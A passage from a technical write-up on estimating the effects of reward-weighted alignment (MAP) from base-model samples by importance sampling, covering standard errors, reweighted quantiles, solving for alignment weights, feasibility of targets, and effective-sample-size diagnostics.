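SE = √( Σ (m̂(xi) − m̂)² / (N(N − 1)) )

where m̂ is the average of the N estimates. This includes both the differences between prompts and the noise within them. For 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, it gives the 0.032 in the table. Treating the 128,000 responses as independent would give about 0.007.

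Clustering cannot reveal the bias, because the bias pushes the estimates for all prompts in the same direction. One can estimate the bias by splitting each prompt's responses into two halves, computing the overall estimate from each half, and averaging the two results. If the bias follows the 1/J pattern, the estimate from all J responses exceeds that average by about b/J, which is also about how far that estimate falls below the true value.

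## Estimating quantiles after alignment

Two models can have the same average harmlessness score even if one writes many more harmful responses. A developer who cares about the worst responses therefore needs quantiles of the scores as well as their average. The τ quantile is the score at or below which a proportion τ of responses fall. For example, 5% of responses score at or below the 5% quantile.

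MAP also uses quantiles, but to set targets for the average score after alignment. Its 80% target is the 80% quantile of the base model's scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, meeting the target raises the average by 0.84 base standard deviations, and half of the aligned responses still score below the target. The aligned model's own 80% quantile is then 1.68 standard deviations above the base model's average, and its 5% quantile is 0.80 below it.

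### Quantiles of the base scores

A base quantile needs no weights. The developer sorts the n scores and takes the one in position nτ, rounded up. In large samples its standard error is

SE = √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f0(q)

where f0(q) is the density of the base scores at the quantile q. For the 80% quantile of a bell curve, the density is 0.28 per standard deviation, so a pilot sample of 2,000 gives √(0.16/2,000)/0.28, or 0.032 base standard deviations. This is about 4% of the intended rise of 0.84, and it carries over into the λ that MAP calculates. The bias is much smaller. A formula that Nakayama (2014), in *Confidence Intervals for Quantiles Using Sectioning When Applying Variance-Reduction Techniques*, takes from earlier work puts it at about −0.001.

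Base quantiles also have a confidence interval that works for any continuous distribution. The number of scores at or below the true 80% quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,600 and standard deviation 17.9. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly the 1,565th to the 1,636th smallest score.

A 50% target can change the average score, because the median and the average differ when scores are skewed. MAP's humour scores seem to have a long lower tail, which pulls the average below the median. Wang and colleagues raised average humour on OPT-1.3B from 2.07 to 2.44 with a 50% target.

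### The weighted distribution function

To estimate a quantile after alignment, the developer first estimates the share of aligned responses that score at or below each level t:

F̂(t) = Σ wi·1{ri ≤ t} / Σ wi

Here 1{ri ≤ t} is 1 if response i scores at most t and 0 otherwise. The reweighted quantile q̂ is the smallest t for which F̂(t) is at least τ. To compute it, one sorts the responses from lowest to highest score and adds up their weights until the running total reaches a fraction τ of the total weight.

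The four responses from the earlier example score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and at λ = 1 they have 7%, 20%, 20% and 53% of the weight. The weights add up to 7% at a score of 0, 47% at scores up to 1 and 100% at scores up to 2. The estimated median therefore rises from 1 before alignment to 2 after it.

*The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) studies the error of this weighted distribution as a whole. For a single score, the simplest Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average gap between their quantiles over all levels τ. This distance can be small even when the error at one extreme level is large, so developers who want a particular quantile need the standard error of that quantile.

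### The large-sample variance

Let f be the density of the aligned scores and q the true τ quantile. The variance of q̂ follows in four steps:

1. At the fixed point q, F̂(q) is the reweighted average of a yes/no score, 1{r ≤ q}, whose true aligned average is τ. By the earlier formula, its variance is about E0[w²(1{r ≤ q} − τ)²]/n.
2. Near q, the distribution function rises with slope f(q), so F̂(q̂) − F̂(q) ≈ f(q)·(q̂ − q).
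3. By the definition of q̂, F̂(q̂) ≈ τ. Substituting this gives q̂ − q ≈ (τ − F̂(q))/f(q).
4. Taking the variance of both sides gives

Var(q̂) ≈ E0[w²(1{r ≤ q} − τ)²] / (n·f(q)²)

Step 3 is called a Bahadur representation, after a 1966 result on unweighted quantiles. Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, use it to explain why a quantile estimate has an approximately normal error even though it is not an average. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation* (2021) instead derives the normal limit by calculating the probability that the estimated distribution function has reached τ at a point slightly above or below q.

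Dividing by f(q) makes extreme quantiles hard to estimate even without weights. For a normal distribution, the density at the 95% quantile is about a quarter of the density at the median, so the same error in F̂ moves the estimate about four times as far.

### Lower and upper tails

For a bell-curve score that alignment shifts by δ, weighting by w² centres the curve at 2δ, as before. If z is the τ quantile of a standard bell curve, with density φ(z) there, and Φ is its distribution function, the variance in base standard deviations squared is

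exp(δ²)·[(1 − τ)²·Φ(z − δ) + τ²·(1 − Φ(z − δ))] / (n·φ(z)²)

The table gives the resulting standard errors for a pilot sample of 2,000. The top row is for 2,000 responses drawn directly from the aligned model.

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| Reweighting, δ = 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Reweighting, δ = 0.84 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.135 |
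| Reweighting, δ = 1 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.174 |
| Reweighting, δ = 2 | 0.082 | 0.21 | 1.2 |

At δ = 1, reweighting estimates the 5% quantile more precisely than direct sampling does, but its standard error for the 95% quantile is nearly four times that of direct sampling. This is because the aligned 5% quantile is only 0.64 standard deviations below the base average, so about 520 of the 2,000 base responses score below it. The aligned 95% quantile is 2.64 standard deviations above the base average, and only about 8 base responses score higher. If the 2,000 responses were sampled directly from the aligned model, about 100 would fall beyond each quantile.

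The pilot sample is as precise as about 5,650 direct draws for the 5% quantile, 736 for the median and 148 for the 95% quantile. For any continuous score, the figure for the median equals the effective sample size, as it did for a yes/no value with an aligned rate of one half.

This helps a developer who aligns a model for harmlessness and wants to know how harmful its worst 5% of responses will be. If the developer aligns for helpfulness instead, harmlessness may fall, and its lower tail then lies where there are fewer base responses. Suppose both scores follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.5, close to the rough estimate from MAP's results on Llama2-7B-chat. If alignment raises helpfulness by one standard deviation, harmlessness falls by half a standard deviation. The standard error of the 5% quantile of harmlessness is then 0.12 instead of 0.028, and the standard error of the 95%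 quantile is 0.046.

### The highest observed score

Like a reweighted average, a reweighted quantile cannot exceed the highest score in the sample, because F̂(t) reaches 1 there.

At δ = 2, the true 95% quantile is 3.64 base standard deviations above the base average. About 77% of pilot samples of 2,000 responses contain no score that high, so their estimates must be too low. The highest score in a typical sample is about 3.4, and that one response has around 6% of the total weight. Because this is more than 5%, the estimated 95% quantile is the sample maximum. The standard error of 1.2 in the table does not apply here, because the large-sample formula assumes many responses on both sides of the quantile.

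### Methods from finance

Much of the theory comes from finance, where a quantile of a portfolio's losses is called its value at risk. Analysts there usually know the exact normalised weights. According to Nakayama, Peter Glynn proposed two quantile estimators for this case in 1996. One estimates F(t) by adding the weights of scores up to t and dividing by n. The other adds the weights of scores above t, divides by n and subtracts the result from 1. The two estimates differ because exact weights average 1 in expectation but not in every sample.

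Glynn recommended adding up the weights from the lower end for low quantiles and from the upper end for high ones. For the bell curve at δ = 1 with 2,000 samples, adding from the lower end gives standard errors of 0.020 for the 5% quantile and 0.23 for the 95% quantile, while adding from the upper end gives 0.29 and 0.18. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the reweighted quantile does, gives 0.028 and 0.174. This avoids the large lower-tail error of adding from the upper end, and the answer is always finite. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) derives a condition for estimates of this kind to be finite, which implies that the version that adds from the upper end is finite only if the weights average more than 1 − τ.

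Glynn's proof of a normal limit requires the weights to have a finite third moment. If the weights have a power-law tail, the tail index k must be below one third. In 2012, *Confidence intervals for quantiles when applying variance-reduction techniques* relaxed this to slightly more than a finite second moment, and only for the weights that the estimator sums, which lie on one side of the quantile. If the score whose quantile is being estimated is the only one in the exponent, samples that score below a low quantile have bounded weights. The estimator that sums from the lower end then has a normal limit even when the full set of weights has infinite variance. The reweighted quantile lacks this advantage because its denominator includes every weight.

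Exact weights are sometimes available for language models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile level among base-model responses to the same prompt. If rewards are continuous, these levels are uniform between 0 and 1, so Z is exactly (exp(λ) − 1)/λ. The aligned distribution of the levels is then known too. The τ quantile of the original reward after alignment equals the base quantile at level

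log(1 + τ·(exp(λ) − 1)) / λ

At λ = 2, the aligned median is the base model's 72% quantile. A developer can read it from the sorted base scores and use the unweighted standard error. This works for one prompt at a time, and only when alignment rewards the quantile level itself.

Finance also offers impressive results for extreme quantiles, but they depend on choosing the sampling distribution, which is fixed when a developer reweights base-model responses. In a 2000 paper on value at risk, Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin use a quadratic approximation of the portfolio's value to choose a sampling distribution for estimating loss probabilities. Nakayama applies the same general idea to the completion time of a project with 15 random activities, making long completion times more common in the simulation. With 6,400 runs, his interval for the 99% quantile has an average half-width of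 0.13, compared with 0.51 for ordinary simulation.

Some work on language models changes the sampling distribution to estimate the probability of a rare output rather than a quantile. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For most prompts, its estimates from 1,000 samples agree with direct estimates from 10,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies rare values of a readability score and also describes sampling from a mixture of distributions. Estimating such probabilities at many thresholds would approximate the distribution function, which could then be inverted to get quantiles.

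### Confidence intervals

The binomial interval for base quantiles does not work with weights. As Dong and Nakayama point out, the weighted count of scores below q no longer has a binomial distribution. One replacement inverts the weighted distribution function:

1. Find q̂ and calculate the standard error of F̂ there, s = √(Σ wi²·(1{ri ≤ q̂} − τ)²) / Σ wi.
2. Read off the reweighted quantiles at levels τ − 1.96·s and τ + 1.96·s.

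This gives an approximate 95% interval without an estimate of the density f. For the bell curve at δ = 1 and n = 2,000, s is about 0.018 at the 95% quantile, so the two levels are 91.5% and 98.5%. The corresponding scores are about 2.37 and 3.17, and the true value is 2.64. The interval extends further above the true value than below it because high scores are more spread out.

The sample provides no upper limit for the quantile when the upper level exceeds 100%. For the 99% quantile in the same example, s is 0.011 and the upper level is 101.2%. The upper level also exceeds 100% for the 95% quantile at δ = 2. Software that caps the level at 100% will report the highest observed score as if it were the upper limit. Even a level below 100% can be misleading, because s is calculated from the sampled weights and will be too small if the sample lacks the high-scoring responses.

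Chu and Nakayama (2010), in *Confidence intervals for quantiles and value-at-risk when applying importance sampling*, estimate the variance of q̂ directly, which requires an estimate of 1/f(q). Their later method estimates 1/f(q) by dividing the gap between two nearby quantiles by the difference in their levels. The user has to choose how far apart the levels are, and near the top of the distribution the upper level can again exceed 100%. Nakayama adjusted the levels when this happened in his tests. For the 99.9% quantile with 1,600 weighted runs, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 99.3% of the time and were 60% wider than intervals based on the true density.

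The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without the density or the variance formula. The developer draws n responses from the pilot sample with replacement, keeping each score with its weight, and recalculates the quantile. After repeating this a few thousand times, the developer takes the middle 95% of the recalculated quantiles as the interval. Liu and Yang studied the bootstrap for importance-sampling quantiles in 2012.

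A bootstrap resample contains only scores from the pilot sample, so the upper end of a bootstrap interval never exceeds the sample maximum. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value in at most 23% of pilot samples for the 95% quantile at δ = 2, and in at most 59% for the 99% quantile at δ = 1. Bootstrap intervals are also unstable when one response determines the tail, because each resample omits that response with probability 37%, and the estimate then drops to one of the next few scores.

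Another option is to split the sample into batches and build a confidence interval from the variation between their quantile estimates. A batch's estimate can't exceed the highest score in that batch, so small batches can make the estimates too low. If a pilot sample of 2,000 is split into ten batches, each has a 44% chance of containing no score above the aligned 95% quantile at δ = 1. Batching centres the interval on the average of the batch estimates, so the centre has the same bias as they do. Sectioning, which Nakayama extends to weighted samples, centres it on the estimate from the full sample. In his most extreme test, with 100 weighted runs in 20 batches and a 99.9% quantile, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 18.6% of the time with batching and 98.8% with sectioning. His sampling distribution favoured the tail being estimated, which base-model sampling does not, so sectioning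 may do much worse for an aligned model's upper tail.

### Quantiles over many prompts

With many prompts, the developer must again normalise the weights within each prompt. The developer calculates F̂(t) for each prompt, averages these functions over prompts and inverts the average to get the quantile. Averaging the prompts' quantiles instead gives a different answer. If every response to half of the prompts scores 0 and every response to the other half scores 1, the average of the prompts' 5% quantiles is 0.5, but the 5% quantile of all responses is 0.

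As with averages, one response per prompt gives only the base model's quantile, and J responses per prompt leave a bias of order 1/J. Suppose values follow the same bell curve for every prompt, alignment shifts it by one standard deviation, and J is 128. The leading terms of the bias are then −0.009 for the 5% quantile, −0.018 for the median and −0.043 for the 95% quantile. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the 95% quantile is 0.022, about half its bias.

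A developer should compute bootstrap intervals by resampling whole prompts. Like clustered standard errors, these intervals do not reveal this bias, but the developer can estimate the bias by splitting each prompt's responses in half, as for averages.

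## Solving for the alignment weights and checking the values obtained

Until now λ was fixed in advance. In MAP, the user fixes the targets c instead, and the procedure solves for λ. With n scored responses, where ri now stands for the vector of all the scores of response i, it maximises

g_n(λ) = λ·c − log[ (1/n)·Σ exp(λ·ri) ], over λ ≥ 0

The derivative of g_n with respect to a value's weight is that value's target minus its reweighted average. At the solution, on the pilot sample, every value with a positive weight therefore meets its target exactly, which makes the target binding, and every value with zero weight is at or above its target.

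Statisticians call this method exponential tilting. *A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) cites Schennach's 2005 result that this method gives the weights closest to equal, in KL divergence, among all those that make the sample's averages meet the targets.

The binding averages equal their targets on any sample that has a solution, however small or unrepresentative, so the match is not evidence of accuracy. For example, the base model with four equally likely responses that score 0, 1, 1 and 2 requires λ = 1 to reach a target of 1.46. If a pilot sample of four contains the scores 0, 1, 2 and 2, the solution is instead λ = 0.33. The reweighted average on the sample is 1.46, as required, but the true aligned average at λ = 0.33 is only 1.16.

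### The error in λ

Let λ be the correct weights for the binding values, λ̂ the solution on the sample, and V the covariance matrix of the binding scores under the aligned distribution. For simplicity, we again assume that all responses come from one distribution. With many prompts, the sample weights need normalising within each prompt, and V is the average within-prompt covariance.

1. By construction, m̂(λ̂) = c.
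2. Near λ, the averages change at the rate V, so m̂(λ̂) ≈ m̂(λ) + V(λ̂ − λ).
3. Combining the two gives λ̂ − λ ≈ −V⁻¹(m̂(λ) − c).

The variance of the solution is therefore

Var(λ̂) ≈ V⁻¹·S·V⁻¹/n, where S = E0[w²(r − c)(r − c)ᵀ]

For a single value, the standard error of λ̂ is the standard error of the reweighted average divided by the aligned variance of the score. In the four-response example with 2,000 draws, that is 0.015/0.39, or about 0.04.

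A developer usually cares more about the values λ produces than about λ itself. At λ̂, the true aligned average is c + V(λ̂ − λ), which is approximately c − (m̂(λ) − c). It therefore misses the target by about the same amount as the reweighted average at a fixed λ misses the true average, but in the opposite direction. The earlier standard error thus also describes the aligned model's distance from its target. For a bell-curve score with its target at the 80% quantile, a pilot sample of 2,000 gives a standard error of 0.042 base standard deviations, or 5% of the intended rise.

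That figure applies when the target is known. If the developer estimates the 80% quantile from the same sample, the error relative to the true quantile falls to about 0.036. A sample with too many high scores overstates both the quantile and the reweighted average, so the two errors partly cancel.

MAP's sample-size bound limits the error in λ, but a large error in λ can also be harmless. If two scores are nearly duplicates, the sample gives little information about how to divide the weight between them, but the division has little effect on the aligned model.

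### How λ responds to the targets

Differentiating m(λ(c)) = c with respect to c gives V·dλ/dc = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

dλ/dc = V⁻¹

Wang and colleagues print −V⁻¹ in their Theorem 4, but their proof gives V⁻¹. It derives −J⁻¹, where J is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, and then shows that J = −V. They suggest using the formula to check whether a slightly higher target remains feasible. The printed sign would imply that a single value needs less weight to reach a higher target. Their Theorem 7, on mistaken reward scores, has a similar error. Adding a positive constant to every score makes a fixed target easier to reach and should lower λ, but the printed formula raises it.

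For two values with unit variance and a correlation of −0.5, raising the helpfulness target by 0.1 adds 0.13 to the helpfulness weight and 0.07 to the harmlessness weight. The increase in the harmlessness weight only keeps average harmlessness unchanged.

### Values without a binding target

Let s be the score of a value with no binding target, such as coherence in a model aligned for helpfulness. Its aligned average is m_s, and its reweighted average at λ is ŝ(λ). Let C be the vector of its aligned covariances with the binding scores. Using λ̂ instead of λ changes the estimate to

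ŝ(λ̂) ≈ ŝ(λ) + C·(λ̂ − λ) ≈ ŝ(λ) − B·(m̂(λ) − c), where B = V⁻¹C

B contains the coefficients of a linear regression of s on the binding scores under the aligned distribution. The error of the estimate is therefore an average of weighted regression residuals:

ŝ(λ̂) − m_s ≈ (1/n)·Σ wi·ei, where ei = (si − m_s) − B·(ri − c)

and its variance is E0[w²e²]/n. If the binding scores predict s perfectly, the residuals and the error are zero. If they are uncorrelated with s under the aligned distribution, B is zero and the variance is the same as for a fixed λ.

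To compute the standard error, the developer regresses s on the binding scores, weighting each sample by its importance weight wi, and then uses the residuals ei to calculate √(Σ wi²·ei²)/Σ wi. If helpfulness and harmlessness follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.5, and only helpfulness has a target, set at its 80% quantile, then 2,000 responses give a standard error for harmlessness of 0.028 standard deviations, as measured under the base model.

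The residual formula gives the standard error for the model that meets the targets exactly, but the developer gets the model at λ̂. Moving from λ to λ̂ shifts both the estimate and the true average of s by C·(λ̂ − λ), so the shift cancels when one subtracts the true average from the estimate. This leaves the fixed-λ error, which has a standard error of 0.035 in this example. The smaller standard error from the residual formula therefore applies when estimating what harmlessness would be if helpfulness met its target, while the larger 0.035 applies when estimating the harmlessness of the model at λ̂.

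### Checking λ on other responses

A developer can test λ̂ by solving for it on half of the pilot sample and computing the reweighted averages on the other half. The gap between a held-out average and its target includes sampling error from both halves. An estimate from half the sample has twice the variance of one from the full sample, so the gap has twice the full-sample standard error. For the bell-curve value above, the gap's standard error is 0.083 base standard deviations, so a gap of that size does not indicate a problem.

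If each prompt has several responses, they should all go into the same half. Otherwise the two halves share prompts, and the check does not measure the error from sampling prompts. A held-out check also cannot reveal high-scoring responses that are missing from both halves. Generating and scoring new responses from the aligned model avoids this problem, but this is only possible after alignment.

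### Targets that a sample cannot reach

Since a reweighted average cannot exceed the highest score in the sample, a target c above that score has no solution, and g_n rises without limit as λ grows. This happens even if the base model occasionally produces responses that score above c.

With several values, a target can be unreachable even when each component is below the highest observed score for that value. The reweighted averages lie in the convex hull of the observed score vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (2023) states that when the averages must equal the target, exponential tilting has a finite objective only if the target lies in this hull. MAP's targets are minimums, so the hull only has to contain a point at least as high as the target on every value.

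*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) bounds the number of draws needed to enclose a target. Let α be the smallest probability, over all linear combinations of the scores, that a response does at least as well as the target. With d values, the number of draws needed to enclose the target half the time lies between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α.

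For three independent bell-curve values, each with a target at its 80% quantile, α is 0.07 and a few hundred responses are ample. If every pair instead has a correlation of −0.4, α is about 1 in 1,800. The target is still feasible for the base model, since bell curves have no upper limit, but at least a third of pilot samples of 2,000 responses would contain none beyond it in the hardest direction, and the procedure would classify the target as infeasible. The remaining samples would give a solution of little use, because the population effective sample size at this target is only 0.05.

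MAP's gradient search works with the logarithm of λ to keep the alignment weights positive, so a weight near zero changes slowly. If the search fails to converge, the cause may therefore be the step size or the number of steps instead of an infeasible target. For a given sample, a linear program can determine whether any non-negative weights on the sampled outputs that sum to one produce averages of at least c.

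### MAP's infeasible palette

In their search, Wang and colleagues found that humour, helpfulness and harmlessness could be raised together to their 80% quantiles for Llama2-7B-chat but not for OPT-1.3B. They conclude that the larger, more complex model allows more flexible alignment.

Their other results weaken that explanation. On film reviews, with positive sentiment in place of humour, the search found a solution for OPT-1.3B with all three values at the 80% quantile. On the dialogue prompts, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more strongly in OPT-1.3B than in Llama2-7B-chat, and a stronger conflict makes a joint target harder to reach whatever the model's size. Aligning OPT-1.3B for helpfulness alone raised helpfulness by 0.72 and lowered harmlessness by 0.60, while doing the same with Llama2-7B-chat raised helpfulness by 0.62 and lowered harmlessness by 0.31.

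The verdict may also be a sampling artefact. To find out, one could:

1. Fix c at the numerical targets from the original sample.
2. Draw larger samples from OPT-1.3B, for example 20,000 and 200,000 responses.
3. For each sample, use a linear program to find how far one can move from the base averages towards c.

If a larger sample reaches c, the original infeasible result was an artefact of the smaller sample. If the reachable fraction levels off below one as the sample grows, the model probably cannot reach the target either. Repeating the test on independent samples of 2,000 would show how often the result changes by chance. Adding responses never shrinks the hull, so it cannot make a feasible, fixed c infeasible. A feasible result still applies only to the pooled problem, where the weights can favour some prompts over others.

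Wang and colleagues ran a related experiment with ambitious targets chosen at random between the 80% quantile and the highest score in the pilot sample. Feasible targets became rarer as the number of values rose from two to six. They attribute this to real trade-offs between values, but a fixed sample size would produce the same pattern, because a sample is less likely to enclose a target that covers more values. The paper also prints example responses from an OPT-1.3B model aligned to the supposedly infeasible palette, but doesn't give the weights used.

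### Predicted and realised averages

The feasible palettes allow a direct test because, on Llama2-7B-chat, Wang and colleagues set the same 80% target for each value whether they aligned it alone or with the other two. Resampling should therefore produce about the same rise in each value both times.

| Value | Rise when aligned alone | Rise in the joint palette |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 1.61 | 1.57 |
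| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Harmlessness | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Helpfulness hardly changed with the joint palette, although its reweighted average on the pilot sample must have met the target if the search converged. Raising all three targets from the 70% to the 80% quantile lowered average helpfulness from −0.87 to −0.93.

Error in λ could explain a miss of this size. The shortfall of 0.54 is a little over half a base standard deviation, and the earlier rough estimate of the standard error for this palette was 0.3 to 0.7. Choosing among only 16 candidates could also have caused the shortfall. The humour weight rose from 2.02 to 5.94 between the two palettes, so most choices may have depended on humour, with helpfulness having little effect. A third possible cause is pooling the weights across prompts. These causes could be tested separately by solving for λ on a new pilot sample, increasing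 the number of candidates, and normalising the weights within prompts, changing one thing at a time.

Random targets gave similar results. Wang and colleagues drew targets above the base averages for OPT-1.3B, kept those that their search found feasible, and solved for λ. Every solution should have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, but only 55% did with resampling and 52% with fine-tuning. Random weights did worse, improving both values in 21% of cases with resampling and 35% with fine-tuning.

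### The ideal distribution and the trained model

Resampling and fine-tuning use the same λ, so pilot-sample error cannot explain a difference between their results. For the 70% palette on OPT-1.3B, the difference is large:

| Value | Original model | Resampling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 2.07 | 2.49 | 2.17 |
| Helpfulness | −1.47 | −1.29 | −2.28 |
| Harmlessness | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
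| Diversity | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Perplexity (sign reversed) | −3.34 | −3.14 | −5.04 |

Resampling improved five of the six values and left the sixth, diversity, unchanged. Fine-tuning made helpfulness worse than before alignment and lowered all three values that the palette was meant to preserve.

These figures give a lower limit on the distance between the fine-tuned model and the ideal aligned distribution. The identity behind the aligned distribution gives, for any model p and averaged over prompts,

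E_p[λ·r] − KL(p‖p0) = E_x[log Z(x)] − KL(p‖p_λ)

With the reported weights, the argument runs as follows:

1. The average of λ·r is 30.9 for the resampled responses. Their KL divergence from the base model is at most log 16, or 2.8, so the average of log Z(x) is at least 28.1.
2. The average of λ·r is 25.8 for the fine-tuned model, so the left-hand side is at most 25.8.
3. KL(p‖p_λ) is therefore at least 2.3 nats, give or take a few tenths for noise in the reported averages.

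The bound holds for any λ the pilot sample produces. A larger pilot sample would change the λ that the developer trains for, but it would not make the training more successful.

The size of the KL penalty, β, is another possible source of mismatch. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2 requires the reward β·λ·r, but their algorithm trains on λ·r and leaves unlisted settings at the software's defaults. Unless β is 1, the optimum has weights λ/β instead of λ. A mismatched β alone cannot explain the results. If β were below 1, the optimum would have a higher average λ·r than the ideal distribution, but the fine-tuned model gained only 1.2 in λ·r, compared with 6.3 for resampling. If β were far above 1, the model would stay close to the base model, but its coherence collapsed.

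Fine-tuning worked much better when the weights were small. For helpfulness alone (λ = 0.72), fine-tuning reached an average of −0.66 and resampling reached −0.75. For humour alone (λ = 16.44), fine-tuning moved the average only from 2.07 to 2.08, and coherence fell to 0.09.

Huang and colleagues got more encouraging results. They solved for λ at eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each. Instead of using PPO, they trained on preferences between pairs of responses, which they simulated from the weighted scores. They then scored two responses to every test prompt. The measured safety gains followed the predicted curve well and nearly met the required margins. The same scoring model produced the predictions and the measurements, so the experiment tests sampling and training but not whether the scores reflect real safety.

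Theory gives little assurance that a trained network will reach the ideal. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the problem is non-concave when the model is a network with adjustable parameters. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves an error bound that contains the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

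A developer can instead adjust λ during training, raising a weight whenever the current model's measured average falls short of its target. The adjustments are then based on the trained model rather than the ideal one. But they require repeated generation and training, which solving for λ in advance was meant to avoid.

### Weights from a trained model's probabilities

Once a trained model p exists, base-model responses can also estimate that model's averages. The weight of a response is then

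v(y) = p(y|x)/p0(y|x)

This requires the probabilities that both models give to each response, but it removes the gap between the ideal and the trained model. The weight also averages exactly 1 for every prompt, so there is no need to estimate Z(x), and a sample with one response per prompt is usable. A developer might use such weights when scoring is expensive, for instance to reuse human ratings of base-model responses.

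The ratio also allows a check on training. If the trained model were ideal, log v would equal λ·r minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt would differ in log v by λ times their difference in score. Huang and colleagues used this relationship in a second method that solves for λ using log-probability ratios from separately trained models instead of reward scores. It performed slightly worse than their score-based method, and they attribute the gap mainly to imperfect training of those models.

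The weight v can become very large or very small for long responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so v is a product of token ratios. For a 500-token response, v is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, if the trained model makes every token 1.01 times as likely, and about 0.007 if it makes every token 0.99 times as likely. The weights exp(λ·r) do not have this problem when the scores are bounded, because they depend only on the final score.

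*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the variance of the ratio never falls as more tokens are included, and that it rises whenever the two models still differ on some continuation the base model could write. The proof splits the ratio into one factor for the tokens so far and another for the rest. The second factor averages 1 given the first, so it cannot reduce the variance. If the token ratios are independent, their mean squares multiply. Suppose each ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. Its mean square is 1.01, so 1 + χ² is 1.6 for 50 tokens and 145 for 500. A sample of 2,000 then has an effective sample size of about 1,200 for 50 tokens and 14 for 500.

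Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it updates a model using responses from a slightly older version. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), the exact gradient with whole-response weights is usually intractable because the response probabilities have a large numerical range and high variance. Correcting each token separately reduces the variance, but *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) points out that this does not correct the distribution of the preceding text. That paper favours whole-response weights, with clipping to limit extreme values.

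Another common remedy, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), takes the T-th root of the ratio for a response of T tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) presents it as a way to stop the product from exploding or vanishing as responses get longer. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) states that if every token's log-ratio lies between −L and L, the full ratio lies between exp(−LT) and exp(LT), but its root lies between exp(−L) and exp(L). With L = 0.1 and T = 500, the limits for the root are 0.90 and 1.11. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) adopts the root because a few tokens could otherwise swing the weight wildly.

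The root can stabilise training, but it is not the importance weight for the trained model. If every response has 500 tokens, weighting by the root targets a distribution proportional to p0 raised to the power 499/500 times p raised to the power 1/500. The reweighted average then stays close to the base model's average, and its small standard error doesn't measure how far it is from the trained model's average. For long responses, sampling the trained model directly usually works better. In the example above, 15 new responses from the trained model would give a better estimate than the 2,000 reweighted ones.

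## Diagnostics and how they fail

Before alignment, a developer can judge a reweighted average only from the pilot sample. Several diagnostics measure how unevenly the weights are spread, but because they are computed from the sample, they cannot reflect high-scoring responses that it lacks.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which all of these diagnostics fail. In alignment terms, the base model writes each of N = 10,000 responses with equal probability, and all but one have the same score. The exception, the hidden response, has just over half the probability under the aligned model. This requires λ·r to be log(10,001) ≈ 9.2 higher for the hidden response than for the others. Its normalised weight is then about 5,000, while every other response has a weight of 0.5.

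About 82% of pilot samples of 2,000 responses do not contain the hidden response. All the weights in such a sample are equal, so the plug-in effective sample size is 2,000, the maximum possible, although the population value, n/(1 + χ²), is 0.8. If the developer uses the sample to estimate how often the aligned model gives the hidden response, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, but the true rate is one half.

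If the hidden response appears once in the sample, it has 83% of the total weight and the ESS falls to 1.4, which is a clear warning. The estimated rate of 0.83 is still wrong, and the estimate becomes accurate only when n is much larger than N.

Knowing the true KL divergence would not help either. It is 3.9 nats, so the exp(KL) rule gives a sample size of only 50. That rule relies on log w staying close to its average under the aligned distribution, but here log w is −0.7 or 8.5 with about equal probability.

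Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, call such examples artificial and report that they have not seen this behaviour in any of their simulations or applications, except in very small samples. But most of their applications are statistical models with smooth probability densities, and a reward model's scores for text need not vary smoothly. A rare response that exploits a flaw in the reward model could behave like the hidden response. A gap of 9.2 is also not extreme, since MAP's joint palette on Llama2-7B-chat raised the average of λ·r by 10.7.

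### Plug-in effective sample size

A low plug-in ESS usually indicates an imprecise estimate, although it can understate the precision for a particular value average, as in the citation example. A high ESS can mean either that the aligned distribution is close to the base distribution or that the sample lacks the responses with large weights.

The plug-in effective sample size (ESS) is never below 1, so it can't reveal the worst cases, where the population ESS is below 1. For example, with a normally distributed score and a shift of three standard deviations, 2,000 samples have a population ESS of only 0.25.

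With many prompts, the developer should calculate ESS from the same weights as the estimate, normalised within each prompt. Each prompt then has an ESS between 1 and J. With one response per prompt, every prompt has the maximum ESS of 1, even though the estimate is just the base model's average.

### The estimated variance

For an average that uses exact normalised weights, the usual variance estimate is

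v = (1/n²)·Σ wi²·ri² − m̂²/n, where m̂ = (1/n)·Σ wi·ri

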